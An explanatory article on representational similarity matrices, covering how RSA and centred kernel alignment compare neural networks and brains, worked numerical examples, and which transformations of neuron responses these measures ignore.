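# Representational similarity matrices: how they compare neural networks, and which transformations they ignore

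## How a representational similarity matrix is built and compared

A representational similarity matrix (RSM) is a square table that describes how a neural network responds to a fixed set of inputs. The rows and columns both list the inputs, and each cell gives the similarity between the network's responses to its row's input and its column's input. The network can be artificial, such as a program that classifies photographs, or a patch of an animal's brain. Neuroscientists use RSMs to test computer models of perception against brain recordings and to compare the brains of different people or species. Machine-learning researchers use them to check whether networks with different sizes or training have come to represent inputs in similar ways.

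An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. The list of all activations in a layer is that layer's response to the input, also called its representation of the input. If the layer has p neurons, the response is a list of p numbers, or a point in a p-dimensional space called the response space. Brain recordings give the same kind of list, containing the firing rates of single cells or, in functional MRI, the signals from voxels, which are small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons.

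The matrix has no entries for individual neurons, and some changes to the responses do not alter it. Researchers disagree about whether it leaves out the right amount of information, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the matrix is built.

### Two networks have no matching neurons

Suppose a researcher shows the same n images to two networks and records the responses in two matrices, X for one network and Y for the other, each with one row per image and one column per neuron. Subtracting one matrix from the other does not reliably measure how far the networks differ. If one layer has 512 neurons and the other has 2,048, the matrices have different widths and cannot be subtracted. Even when the widths match, the neurons come in an arbitrary order, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing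 Neural Representations*, so there is no reason to expect the raw difference to mean anything. Two copies of one network with their neurons listed in different orders would appear different, although they compute exactly the same thing.

Matching units one to one is even harder when brains are involved. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, thinks a precise neuron-to-neuron mapping is unlikely to exist even between corresponding brain regions in two members of one species. He likens the fine pattern of activity to fingerprints, which differ from person to person although the fingers do the same job. A voxel pools many cells, so it has no single counterpart among a model's units.

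Harvey and colleagues sort the ways around this problem into two families. Some measures align the networks by finding the regression, rotation or reordering that best maps one network's neurons onto the other's, then score the remaining mismatch. Others compare relations among the stimuli, without matching neurons. Both networks are given the same images, so a table of relations between images has the same size and labels for each network, and the two tables can be compared cell by cell. RSMs belong to this second family, but the families overlap. Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance, an alignment measure (the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection), equals the distance between RSMs under a metric that physicists use to compare quantum states.

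### From responses to a matrix

The researcher first chooses the probe stimuli, the n inputs that every system will receive. Conclusions depend on this choice because the matrix contains no information about other stimuli. Kriegeskorte recommends using a large, varied set and treating each stimulus as a separate case, so that researchers do not have to decide in advance which categories matter. In a brain experiment, however, using more stimuli leaves time for fewer repetitions of each.

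The researcher next records X. Some artificial networks arrange their activations in a grid, which the researcher flattens into one long row.

The third step is to choose a function that takes two rows of X and returns a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the RSM entry for stimuli i and j as s(xᵢ, xⱼ), where xᵢ is the response to stimulus i and s is the similarity function the researcher chooses. Most researchers use one of four functions.

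| Function | How to compute it for two responses | What it disregards |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Multiply the activations neuron by neuron and add up | Nothing about response strength |
| Cosine | Divide the dot product by the lengths of both responses | The strength of each response |
| Pearson correlation across neurons | Subtract from each response its own average over neurons, then take the cosine | Strength, and any amount added equally to all neurons |
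| Euclidean distance, often squared | Square the differences neuron by neuron and add up (then take the root, if unsquared) | Any amount added to one neuron for all stimuli |

When similarity is measured by the dot product, one multiplication gives the whole matrix, K = XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) contains distances instead, so larger numbers mean less similar responses. A correlation r can be converted to a dissimilarity by taking 1 − r, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. Kriegeskorte prefers dissimilarities because one can read them as distances in a space, with 0 for identical responses.

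Stimulus i is as similar to stimulus j as j is to i, so the matrix is symmetric. For n stimuli, its useful content is the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal, which is 4,950 entries for 100 stimuli.

### Three stimuli and two neurons

A very small case shows all the arithmetic. Network X has two neurons, and its responses to the stimuli A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One neuron responds to A, the other responds to B, and both respond to C. The dot-product RSM is:

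| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There is an oddity here. A has the same similarity to C as to itself, because C evokes a stronger response and the dot product rewards strength. Dividing by the lengths of the responses (1, 1 and √2) removes the effect and gives the cosine RSM:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
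| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| **C** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The squared-distance RDM is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pearson correlation does not work well in a case this small. Both neurons respond equally to C, so subtracting the average leaves (0, 0), and the correlation of C with any other input is undefined. With two neurons, a correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined, and for A and B it is −1. Correlation is a sensible choice for layers with hundreds of neurons, but a nearly flat response still causes trouble there, because dividing by its tiny spread magnifies any noise in it.

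The dot products alone also give the squared distance between i and j, which is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. For A and C, that is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The equivalence result further on relies mainly on this identity.

Network Y has three neurons and responds to the same stimuli with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). C activates one of the same neurons as B and none of the same neurons as A. The squared distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. The response matrices of X and Y have different numbers of columns, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but both networks have a 3 by 3 RDM.

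### Comparing two matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by comparing their matrices. Klabunde and colleagues describe it as a general method in which researchers choose an inner similarity function to fill each matrix and an outer one to compare the two lists of entries below the diagonal. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) named the method in *Representational similarity analysis*, using Pearson correlation as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their values, so only their order matters.

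For the two small networks, the lists of squared distances, in the order AB, AC, BC, are (2, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). Their cosine similarity is (4 + 3 + 1) / √(6 × 14), or 0.87, but their Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 0. The cosine is high because squared distances are never negative, and lists of non-negative numbers tend to point in broadly the same direction. Pearson correlation measures whether the pairs that are further apart than average in one network are also further apart than average in the other. A and B are the furthest apart in Network X but exactly average in Network Y. The averages of the lists are 4/3 and 2, so the deviations are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (0, 1, −1), and their products sum to 0.

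The inner function, which compares the representations of two inputs, also affects the score. If it is the dot product instead of the squared distance, the lists become (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and their Pearson correlation is 0.5. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both functions.

rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, part of the documentation of a Python package for RSA, ranks the outer functions by how much they assume. Measuring the plain distance between two RDMs requires a model to predict the size of every dissimilarity, which is hopeless when signal strength varies from one recording session to the next. Cosine similarity lets the overall scale float but keeps zero meaningful: a predicted dissimilarity of 0 should go with a measured dissimilarity of 0. Pearson correlation gives that up, and rank correlations give up the straight-line relation as well. Ordinary Spearman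 correlation has a flaw of its own, in that it favours models that predict ties. If the true dissimilarities are 3, 2 and 1 and a model predicts 2, 1 and 1, Spearman correlation is 0.87, while breaking the tie at random would give 0.75 on average. The package recommends the average.

The diagonal of an RDM is zero for every network, so including it, which is an easy mistake, makes two RDMs look more similar than they are. For the two small RDMs, using all nine cells raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.70.

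### Centred kernel alignment

The usual score in machine learning is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues adopted for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). A kernel here is a similarity function with certain mathematical guarantees, and the dot product is the simplest example. CKA centres two dot-product RSMs and takes their cosine similarity.

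Centring means subtracting each neuron's average over the stimuli, so that a neuron that is equally active for every stimulus contributes nothing. It is a different operation from the subtraction inside Pearson correlation, which removes each stimulus's average over the neurons. In matrix terms, let H be the n by n matrix with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Then HX is the centred response matrix and HKH is the centred RSM, whose rows and columns all add up to zero. With L = YYᵀ for the other network, the definition is

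CKA = tr(HKH · HLH) / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal of a matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. For symmetric matrices the numerator amounts to multiplying the two centred RSMs cell by cell and adding up. Unlike most forms of RSA, CKA keeps the diagonal, which after centring is no longer the same for every network. Kornblith and colleagues write the formula in terms of the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic for detecting dependence between two sets of variables. For dot products HSIC is the numerator above divided by (n − 1)², and the divisor cancels in the ratio.

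For Network X, the centred RSM, multiplied by 9 to avoid fractions, has the rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). For Network Y, the rows are (9, −3, −6), (−3, 3, 0) and (−6, 0, 6). The cell-by-cell products add up to 108, and the squared entries add up to 90 for X and 216 for Y. CKA is therefore 108 / √(90 × 216), or about 0.77.

There is a second way to reach the same number. If X and Y already have centred columns, then

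CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of two neurons, one from each network, and measures how strongly they vary together. Comparing the networks' similarity structures stimulus by stimulus therefore gives the same result as summing the squares of these dot products. The example has six such pairs of neurons, and their squared dot products sum to 4/3. This equals the earlier numerator, 108, divided by 81 to remove the factor of 9 from both matrices. CKA never falls below 0 because a sum of squares cannot be negative. The second formula also takes less computation when there are many more stimuli than neurons.

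### Centring makes RSA and CKA agree

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the difference between RSA and CKA is mostly superficial. CKA with dot products (linear CKA) equals RSA on squared Euclidean distances, provided that RSA also centres its matrices and compares them by cosine similarity. For some years the two had looked like rival methods, with RSA used mainly in neuroscience, CKA mainly in deep learning, and few citations between the two literatures.

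The squared distance Dᵢⱼ is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Multiplying D by H on both sides subtracts the average of every row and every column. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j, so HDH = −2HKH. Each network's centred RDM is therefore its centred RSM times −2. Multiplying both matrices by the same factor does not change their cosine similarity, so the centred RDMs have the same cosine similarity as the centred RSMs. In the running example, centring the RDMs lowers their cosine similarity from 0.87 to 0.77, which is the value of CKA.

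Whether RSA should centre is a separate question, which Williams illustrates with a minimal example of three stimuli and networks of two neurons. CKA gives 0, its lowest possible value, while uncentred RSA gives about 1/3. The same scores arise if one network's responses to A, B and C lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line and the other's lie at 0, 1 and 0. The squared distances, in the order AB, AC, BC, are then (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 2 / √(18 × 2), exactly 1/3. The two arrangements seem to have very little in common, since the first network places B midway between A and C, while the second gives A and C the same response and sets B apart.

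Williams adds that the uncentred score for three stimuli cannot fall below 1/3. If the three points form a triangle with squared side lengths a, b and c, Heron's formula gives sixteen times its squared area as (a + b + c)² − 2(a² + b² + c²). This cannot be negative, so (a + b + c)² is at least 2(a² + b² + c²). The vector (a, b, c) therefore lies within about 35.3 degrees of the direction (1, 1, 1). Two such vectors are at most about 70.5 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 1/3. The limit exists only because the entries are squared distances between points. A reader who assumes the scale starts at 0 could miss that 0.33 is the lowest possible uncentred score on three stimuli.

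Pearson correlation, the more common remedy for inflated cosines, subtracts the average over all pairs, whereas centring subtracts row and column averages. Pearson correlation gives −1 for (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1). For the same two networks, the cosine is 1/3 without centring and 0 with it, so three standard comparisons give three different results.

Neuroscientists had arrived at the same centred score, linear CKA, for statistical reasons. All dissimilarities that involve stimulus A depend on the same measurement of A, so an error in that measurement affects a whole row of the RDM. The rsatoolbox package offers a "whitened" cosine similarity that corrects for these shared errors. It equals linear CKA, which the package computes instead because it is faster. Centring therefore has a statistical justification as well as giving a tidier scale, though Williams leaves the question of when to centre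 for further research.

The equivalence also holds for nonlinear kernels such as the RBF kernel. This kernel equals 1 for identical responses and decays towards 0 with distance, so the matching dissimilarity rises and then flattens out. CKA with this kernel is a centred form of what neuroscientists call topological RSA, which preserves small distances and treats all large ones as nearly equal. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments. The equivalence does not extend to Spearman correlation, which Williams sets aside as too hard to analyse, so the original 2008 form of RSA remains a distinct measure.

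All of these scores are estimates from a limited sample. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, treat both the stimuli and the neurons as random draws from larger populations and prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The standard calculation is biased partly because it compares each stimulus with itself and, in the terms that normalise the score, each neuron with itself, and these self-comparisons are spuriously large. Corrections reduce CKA's bias but do not remove it. Klabunde and colleagues consider them especially important when there are fewer stimuli than neurons. Xiong and colleagues study the squared distance between centred RSMs, each divided by its number of neurons, which does have an unbiased estimator. Its error shrinks as the numbers of stimuli and neurons grow, at a rate that does not worsen for complicated stimuli such as natural images,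 but the distance lacks CKA's familiar scale from 0 to 1. They do not argue that others should switch to it, and they describe CKA and RSA as more established than the newest alternatives.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of comparing relations came from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations match the relations among the things they represent. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but it need not be square. In 1998 Shimon Edelman based a theory of vision on this idea, in which the visual system represents the similarities between shapes and does not need to reconstruct each shape's geometry.

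The method's use on neural networks grew out of a philosophical debate. Paul Churchland had suggested that a concept's meaning lies in its position in a network's response space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two spaces can be compared only if the dimensions of the spaces mean the same thing, and that how to establish sameness of meaning was the original problem. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that two networks represent things in the same way if the points in their spaces are the same distances apart, whatever the dimensions mean. The correlation between the two sets of distances measures how similar the representations are.

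Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted light measurements from colour samples into five colours. Networks with one or two hidden neurons (those between input and output) failed to learn the task. For networks with three to ten hidden neurons and the same input coding, the distances correlated between networks at 0.93 on average. Their correlation with the distances between the raw inputs was only 0.23 for one coding and 0.33 for another, so the networks had not simply copied a shared input. Agreement between networks with different codings was less consistent. In one experiment it exceeded 0.8 for three codings, but those codings were already correlated before training. In another, networks with two quite different codings agreed at only about 0.3, which they attributed to shorter training. They published a fuller version in 2000.

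Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned the comparison into a general tool for neuroscience eight years later. They wanted to compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, which had no common units, and a matrix indexed by stimuli could be used for all of them. When Kornblith and colleagues took up the approach for deep learning in 2019, they started instead by asking which transformations of the responses a similarity score should ignore.

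## Which transformations leave the matrix unchanged and which change it

If a change to a network's responses leaves every entry of its RSM the same, no formula for comparing RSMs can detect the change. When the entries are dot products, we can work out exactly which changes these are.

Klabunde and colleagues call a measure invariant to a group of transformations if its score stays the same when one transformation from the group is applied to the first network and another to the second. The two transformations can differ, which matters because each network's neurons come in their own arbitrary order.

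### Reordering, rotating and reflecting

Suppose every neuron is swapped for a weighted sum of the existing neurons. The response matrix X becomes XQ, where each column of the p by p matrix Q holds the weights for one new neuron. Q is orthogonal if its columns all have length 1 and meet at right angles. In symbols, QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a square matrix QQᵀ = I then holds as well, so the new RSM is

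(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

which is the old one. That is the whole proof. It assumes nothing about X, so it holds for any stimuli, and for brains as well as for trained or untrained networks.

Reordering the neurons is the simplest case. Its Q has a single 1 in every row and column and 0s elsewhere, so each column has length 1 and no two columns have their 1 in the same row. Another case is flipping the sign of one neuron's responses. Its Q is the identity matrix with one 1 changed to −1, and it reflects the response space. A rotation also qualifies, and it mixes the responses of different neurons.

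Network X has two neurons, which respond to the stimuli A, B and C with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these responses into (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The dot product of A and B is still 0 (−0.5 + 0.5), that of A and C is still 1, and that of C with itself is still 2. But the responses of the individual neurons have changed. Before the rotation, neuron 1 responded to A but not to B. Afterwards, its response is positive for A, negative for B and zero for C, while neuron 2 responds to all three stimuli.

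Squared distances and cosines inherit the invariance, because both follow from dot products alone. So does the RBF kernel, which depends only on distance.

### Equal matrices mean equal geometry

Orthogonal transformations are the only changes, linear or nonlinear, that the dot-product RSM ignores. If two networks of equal width have the same dot-product RSM, then their activation matrices X and Y satisfy Y = XQ for some orthogonal Q. If the widths differ, we can first pad the narrower network's matrix with columns of zeros, which add nothing to any dot product.

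Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, prove a version of this converse from a textbook result about matrices. The central step is short. Pick a few stimuli, numbered 1 to r, whose responses in X are independent of one another and suffice to build all the rest as weighted sums. For any other stimulus k, then, xₖ = a₁x₁ + … + aᵣxᵣ. To see whether the same weights work in Y, look at the size of the error:

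‖yₖ − (a₁y₁ + … + aᵣyᵣ)‖²

Multiplying this out leaves only dot products between responses in Y. Each equals the corresponding dot product in X, so the whole expression equals the corresponding error in X, which is 0. In both networks, every response is therefore a weighted sum of the responses to the same few stimuli, with the same weights. The linear map that takes x₁ to y₁, x₂ to y₂ and so on takes every response in X to its counterpart in Y and preserves all dot products. It is a rotation or a reflection of the subspace that the responses occupy. Outside that subspace, Q can be anything that keeps it orthogonal, since no responses lie there.

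A dot-product RSM does not record the neuron axes, so a researcher cannot recover the original responses from it alone. A standard factorisation writes any such RSM as ZZᵀ, where Z is a table of responses. For the RSM of Network X, it returns (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0). These have the correct lengths, angles and distances, but C now activates only one neuron instead of both, and the RSM doesn't contain the information needed to turn the axes back. The RSM also doesn't record the number of neurons. A three-neuron network with responses (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same RSM as Network X.

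How much information is that? An orthogonal transformation in p dimensions has p(p − 1)/2 adjustable angles. A layer with 512 neurons and 10,000 stimuli has 5.12 million activations, and the angles account for 130,816 of those numbers, or under 3 per cent. The share grows as the stimuli become scarcer. With 2,048 neurons and 100 stimuli there are 204,800 activations, and the RSM has only 5,050 distinct entries. (Counting numbers is no guide to their importance, of course. Someone who studies what single cells respond to will care about exactly the part that has gone.)

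Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that the converse covers only the probe stimuli. If two networks have equal RSMs on 100 images, some Q maps one network's 100 responses onto the other's, but the same Q may not work for a new image. It is sure to work if the response to the new image is a weighted sum of the 100 tested responses, with the same weights in both networks. Researchers cannot check this condition without testing more images.

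If two networks have equal RDMs of Euclidean distances, centring their responses gives them equal dot-product RSMs, so the original responses differ only by an orthogonal transformation and a shift that is the same for every response. If two networks have equal cosine RSMs, their responses differ only by an orthogonal transformation and a separate rescaling of each response.

### Stretches, linear maps and nonlinear maps

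When a general matrix A takes the place of Q, the RSM becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, and AAᵀ no longer cancels. Doubling neuron 1 of Network X is about the mildest example. The responses become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the first row of the RSM goes from (1, 0, 1) to (4, 0, 4):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A neuron's contribution to a dot product grows with the square of its scale, so doubling the neuron's activations quadruples its contribution. This changes the relative distances between points. C used to be equally far from A and B, but its squared distance is now 1 from A and 4 from B.

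A general linear map can do much worse. Let the new neuron 1 be the sum of the two old neurons, and let the new neuron 2 be a tenth of the old neuron 2. The responses to A and B become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). They used to be at right angles and now have a cosine of 0.995. Yet the map is invertible, so the new responses carry the same information as the old ones, and a later layer could undo the change by adjusting its weights. (People who want a looser measure start from this fact.)

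Nonlinear maps are harder to summarize because their effect depends on where the responses lie. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each neuron, which sets negative activations to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no effect on Network X because none of its activations are negative. In the copy rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU changes the response to B from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which raises the dot product of A and B from 0 to 0.5. So two layers can have identical RSMs before a nonlinearity and different ones after it.

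Other nonlinear functions do change Network X's responses. Dividing each response by its total activity leaves the responses to A and B unchanged and moves the response to C to (0.5, 0.5), midway between them. The squared distance from A to C falls from 1 to 0.5, but the cosines don't change, because the division only shortens the response to C.

### How the groups nest

Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers commonly treat as leaving a representation equivalent. In the table, **1** is a column of n ones and b has one entry for each neuron.

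| Group | New response matrix | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | XP | Each neuron's activations, in a new column |
| Orthogonal transformations | XQ | Lengths, angles and distances |
| Isotropic scaling | aX, with a > 0 | Angles and ratios of distances |
| Shifts | X + **1**bᵀ | Distances |
| Invertible linear maps | XA | Which responses are weighted sums of which others |
| Affine maps | XA + **1**bᵀ | Which responses lie on a common line |

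Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is affine. Isotropic scalings are also linear maps, and shifts are affine. A measure that ignores one group of transformations must also ignore every group inside it, so a measure that ignores a larger group treats more networks as equivalent. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neurons in two networks that correlate most strongly, ignores the largest of these groups, the affine maps.

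Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores both orthogonal transformations and the scale of each neuron must also ignore every invertible linear map. Any invertible matrix factors into an orthogonal transformation, a stretch along the axes and another orthogonal transformation, and a measure that ignores each of these factors ignores their product.

If a researcher rescales each neuron to the same variance before computing an RSM, the resulting measure ignores each neuron's scale, so it can no longer ignore rotations unless it ignores all linear maps. For example, network X and a copy of it rotated by 45 degrees have the same RSM before rescaling. Network X's two neurons vary equally, so rescaling them leaves the squared distances AB, AC and BC in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The rotated copy's neurons vary unequally, and rescaling them makes all three distances equal, so the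 two RSMs then differ.

The hierarchy omits some groups. Klabunde and colleagues also describe the group that suits layers with ReLU, which consists of permutations combined with a separate positive scaling for each neuron. This group overlaps with the orthogonal group, but neither contains the other.

### What each similarity function ignores

In the next table, "same" means the transformation never has an effect, and "changes" means it can have one. The first four columns show the effect on the entries of the matrix. The last column shows the effect on the linear CKA score when the transformation is applied to one of the two networks.

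| Change to the responses | Dot product | Cosine | Pearson | Euclidean distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate or reflect | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply all responses by one positive number | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Multiply each response by its own positive number | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
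| Add an amount to one neuron for all stimuli | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add one amount to all neurons for a single stimulus | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Stretch one neuron | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Apply any invertible linear map | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The RBF kernel is affected by the same transformations as Euclidean distance, except for isotropic scaling. Kornblith and colleagues set the kernel's width to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli, so the width scales with the responses and the matrix stays the same.

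Shifts affect cosines but not distances. Suppose neuron 1 in Network X has a higher resting activity, which adds 1 to all its responses. The network's responses become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The distances between them stay the same, but the cosine between A and B rises from 0 to 0.71, because cosines measure angles from the origin and the shift moves the responses relative to it. A researcher who wants to ignore both rotations and shifts can centre each neuron's responses before taking cosines, but the result then depends on the strength of each response.

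### Why Pearson correlation depends on the axes

Pearson correlation across neurons is the exception in the table, and it is also the inner function in the original form of RSA. Suppose a network with three neurons responds to two stimuli with (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1). The patterns are exact opposites around their averages, so their correlation is −1. Flipping the sign of neuron 3 changes the responses to (1, 2, −3) and (3, 2, −1) and raises the correlation to about 0.91, while the dot product stays at 10 and the cosine at 0.71. Flipping neurons 2 and 3 together, which is a rotation by half a turn, also gives a correlation of about 0.91.

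To see what goes wrong, write x̄ for the average of a response x over its p neurons. The correlation of x and y is

(x · y − p x̄ȳ) / √((x · x − p x̄²)(y · y − p ȳ²))

Any orthogonal transformation preserves the dot products, but it can change the averages. A response's average over neurons is its dot product with (1, 1, …, 1), divided by p. Subtracting the average removes the part of the response along this all-ones direction, in which all neurons rise together. The direction is defined by the native axes, so it stays fixed when the responses are transformed. In the example, both averages start at 2, so the numerator is 10 − 12 = −2. After the flip, the averages are 0 and 4/3, so the numerator is 10 − 0 = 10.

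Reordering the neurons doesn't change Pearson correlation, because it leaves the all-ones direction fixed. Rotations around that direction also leave the correlation unchanged, as do reflections that keep or reverse the direction. Other orthogonal transformations can change the correlation.

The problem persists in large layers. In a layer with thousands of neurons, two unrelated responses with activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation close to 0 but a cosine of about 0.75, because three-quarters of each response's squared length lies along the all-ones direction. A random rotation turns that part in a random direction, leaving only about 1/p of the squared length along the all-ones direction, where p is the number of neurons. Subtracting the average then removes almost nothing, so the correlation rises from near 0 to near the cosine, which is still about 0.75. For responses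 that are never negative, such as firing rates, the choice between correlations and cosines can therefore matter a good deal.

The table of similarity functions in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues wrongly marks Pearson correlation as invariant to orthogonal transformations and to shifts. The sign flip is a counterexample to the first claim. For the second, adding 10 to neuron 1 for both stimuli gives (11, 2, 3) and (13, 2, 1), which changes the correlation from −1 to 0.98. Only a shift that adds the same amount to every neuron is guaranteed to leave the correlation unchanged. The survey's overview of complete measures correctly lists RSA in its usual form as not invariant to rotations.

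### What the comparison step ignores

Comparing two matrices can discard further information, such as the overall strength of the responses. Tripling all of a network's responses multiplies its dot products by 9 and its distances by 3. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two usual methods ignore such a factor. In CKA, it cancels when the score is normalised. In RSA with rank correlation, it has no effect because multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change their ranks. A researcher who cares about overall strength can instead use the size of the difference between two RSMs, which does depend on the factor. Klabunde and colleagues list this among the available measures.

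Adding a constant to all the dissimilarities also leaves the Pearson correlation between two RDMs unchanged. Any change that preserves the ranks of the dissimilarities, such as squaring the distances, leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged.

As a result, a perfect score means different things under different comparisons. CKA reaches 1 only when one centred RSM is a positive multiple of the other. By the converse above, the two sets of responses then differ only by an orthogonal transformation, a shift and an overall scaling. A perfect correlation between distances does not guarantee this. In Network X the squared distances AB, AC and BC are 2, 1 and 1, so the stimuli form a triangle with a right angle at C. Suppose another network has squared distances of 3, 1 and 1, which make the angle at C 120 degrees. No rotation, shift or rescaling turns one triangle into the other, but the Pearson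 and Spearman correlations between the two lists of squared distances are exactly 1, while CKA is 0.98. Three stimuli are an extreme case, because with many stimuli the ranks of the distances alone constrain the arrangement quite tightly.

All standard comparisons require the two networks' stimuli to be in the same order, because the stimulus labels are the only link between the networks. Reordering the stimuli multiplies X on the left by a permutation matrix, which shuffles the rows and columns of the RSM. The score stays the same if both networks' stimuli are reordered in the same way, but it becomes meaningless if only one network's are. For example, swapping the labels A and C in Network X changes its list of squared distances from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2). The correlation between these two lists is −0.5, even though they come from the same network.

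### Where an object lies in the image

Networks that process images raise a difficulty that the proofs above do not cover. A convolutional layer applies the same feature detectors, called channels, at every position in the image, so its response is a grid with a list of channel activations at each position. Flattening the grid gives every combination of channel and position its own column in X. The dot product between images i and j is then a sum over positions s,

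Kᵢⱼ = Σₛ vᵢₛ · vⱼₛ

where vᵢₛ is the list of channel activations for image i at position s. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, observe that this sum compares each position only with the same position in the other image. An image and a shifted copy of it can therefore come out as dissimilar, even if the network has detected the same things in both.

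Network X illustrates the problem if its two neurons are a single cat-detecting channel at two positions, left and right. Stimulus A shows a cat on the left, B shows one on the right, and C shows one on each side. The similarity of A and B is 0. Permutation invariance doesn't apply here, because its proof requires the same Q for every stimulus, and moving the cat swaps the two columns for B but not for A.

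Wald and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They shrank photographs to 84 by 84 pixels and cut two 64-by-64-pixel crops from each, from the upper left and lower left, so that the crops shared about two-thirds of their content. They then built RSMs for ten such pairs from the layers of a trained ResNet18 network. In the ordinary RSMs, two crops of the same photograph were hardly more similar than crops of different photographs in every layer but the last. They were only slightly more similar in the last layer, where repeated pooling had already merged neighbouring positions.

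Wald and colleagues rearrange the positions before comparing them. For each pair of images, a matching algorithm pairs every position in one image with a position in the other so that the total of the dot products is as large as possible. A and B in the cat example then have a similarity of 1, the same as each has with itself. In the crop experiment, the matched similarities identified the overlapping pairs at every depth. A 2021 method by Williams and colleagues allowed the whole grid to shift sideways or up and down. Wald and colleagues think this is too restrictive, since a network can also learn to ignore rotations or mirror images, which shifting can't undo.

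They judged the new matrices by two further tests. The first was to find the image most similar to a query among 5,000 frames from videos of everyday scenes, excluding frames from the query's own video. Matching improved the results for all five networks tested, most of all for those built for detailed spatial tasks such as outlining objects. They didn't compare matching with standard retrieval methods, which usually summarise an image in one list of numbers without positions. The second test measured whether two images with similar responses in the last hidden layer also get similar class predictions. Matching strengthened this link in 19 of 21 combinations of network and similarity function, but the link remained weak. The strongest correlation between similarity of responses and difference in predictions was −0.33, where a perfect link would give −1.

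Matching is also slow. The work for each pair of images grows with the cube of the number of positions, and it must be repeated for half the entries in the matrix. An approximation that matches positions in smaller batches ran 36 times faster on grids of 4,096 positions, with an error below 8 per cent. Wald and colleagues still consider grids of 65,536 positions, which some segmentation networks produce, too computationally demanding.

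Klabunde and colleagues describe a less computationally demanding alternative for comparing convolutional layers generally. It treats each position in each image as a separate row, so the columns are channels only. Permuting or rotating the columns then mixes channels without moving values between positions. This preserves the spatial layout, so the comparison still counts differences in layout. Both networks' grids must have the same height and width, or the researcher must resize one of them.

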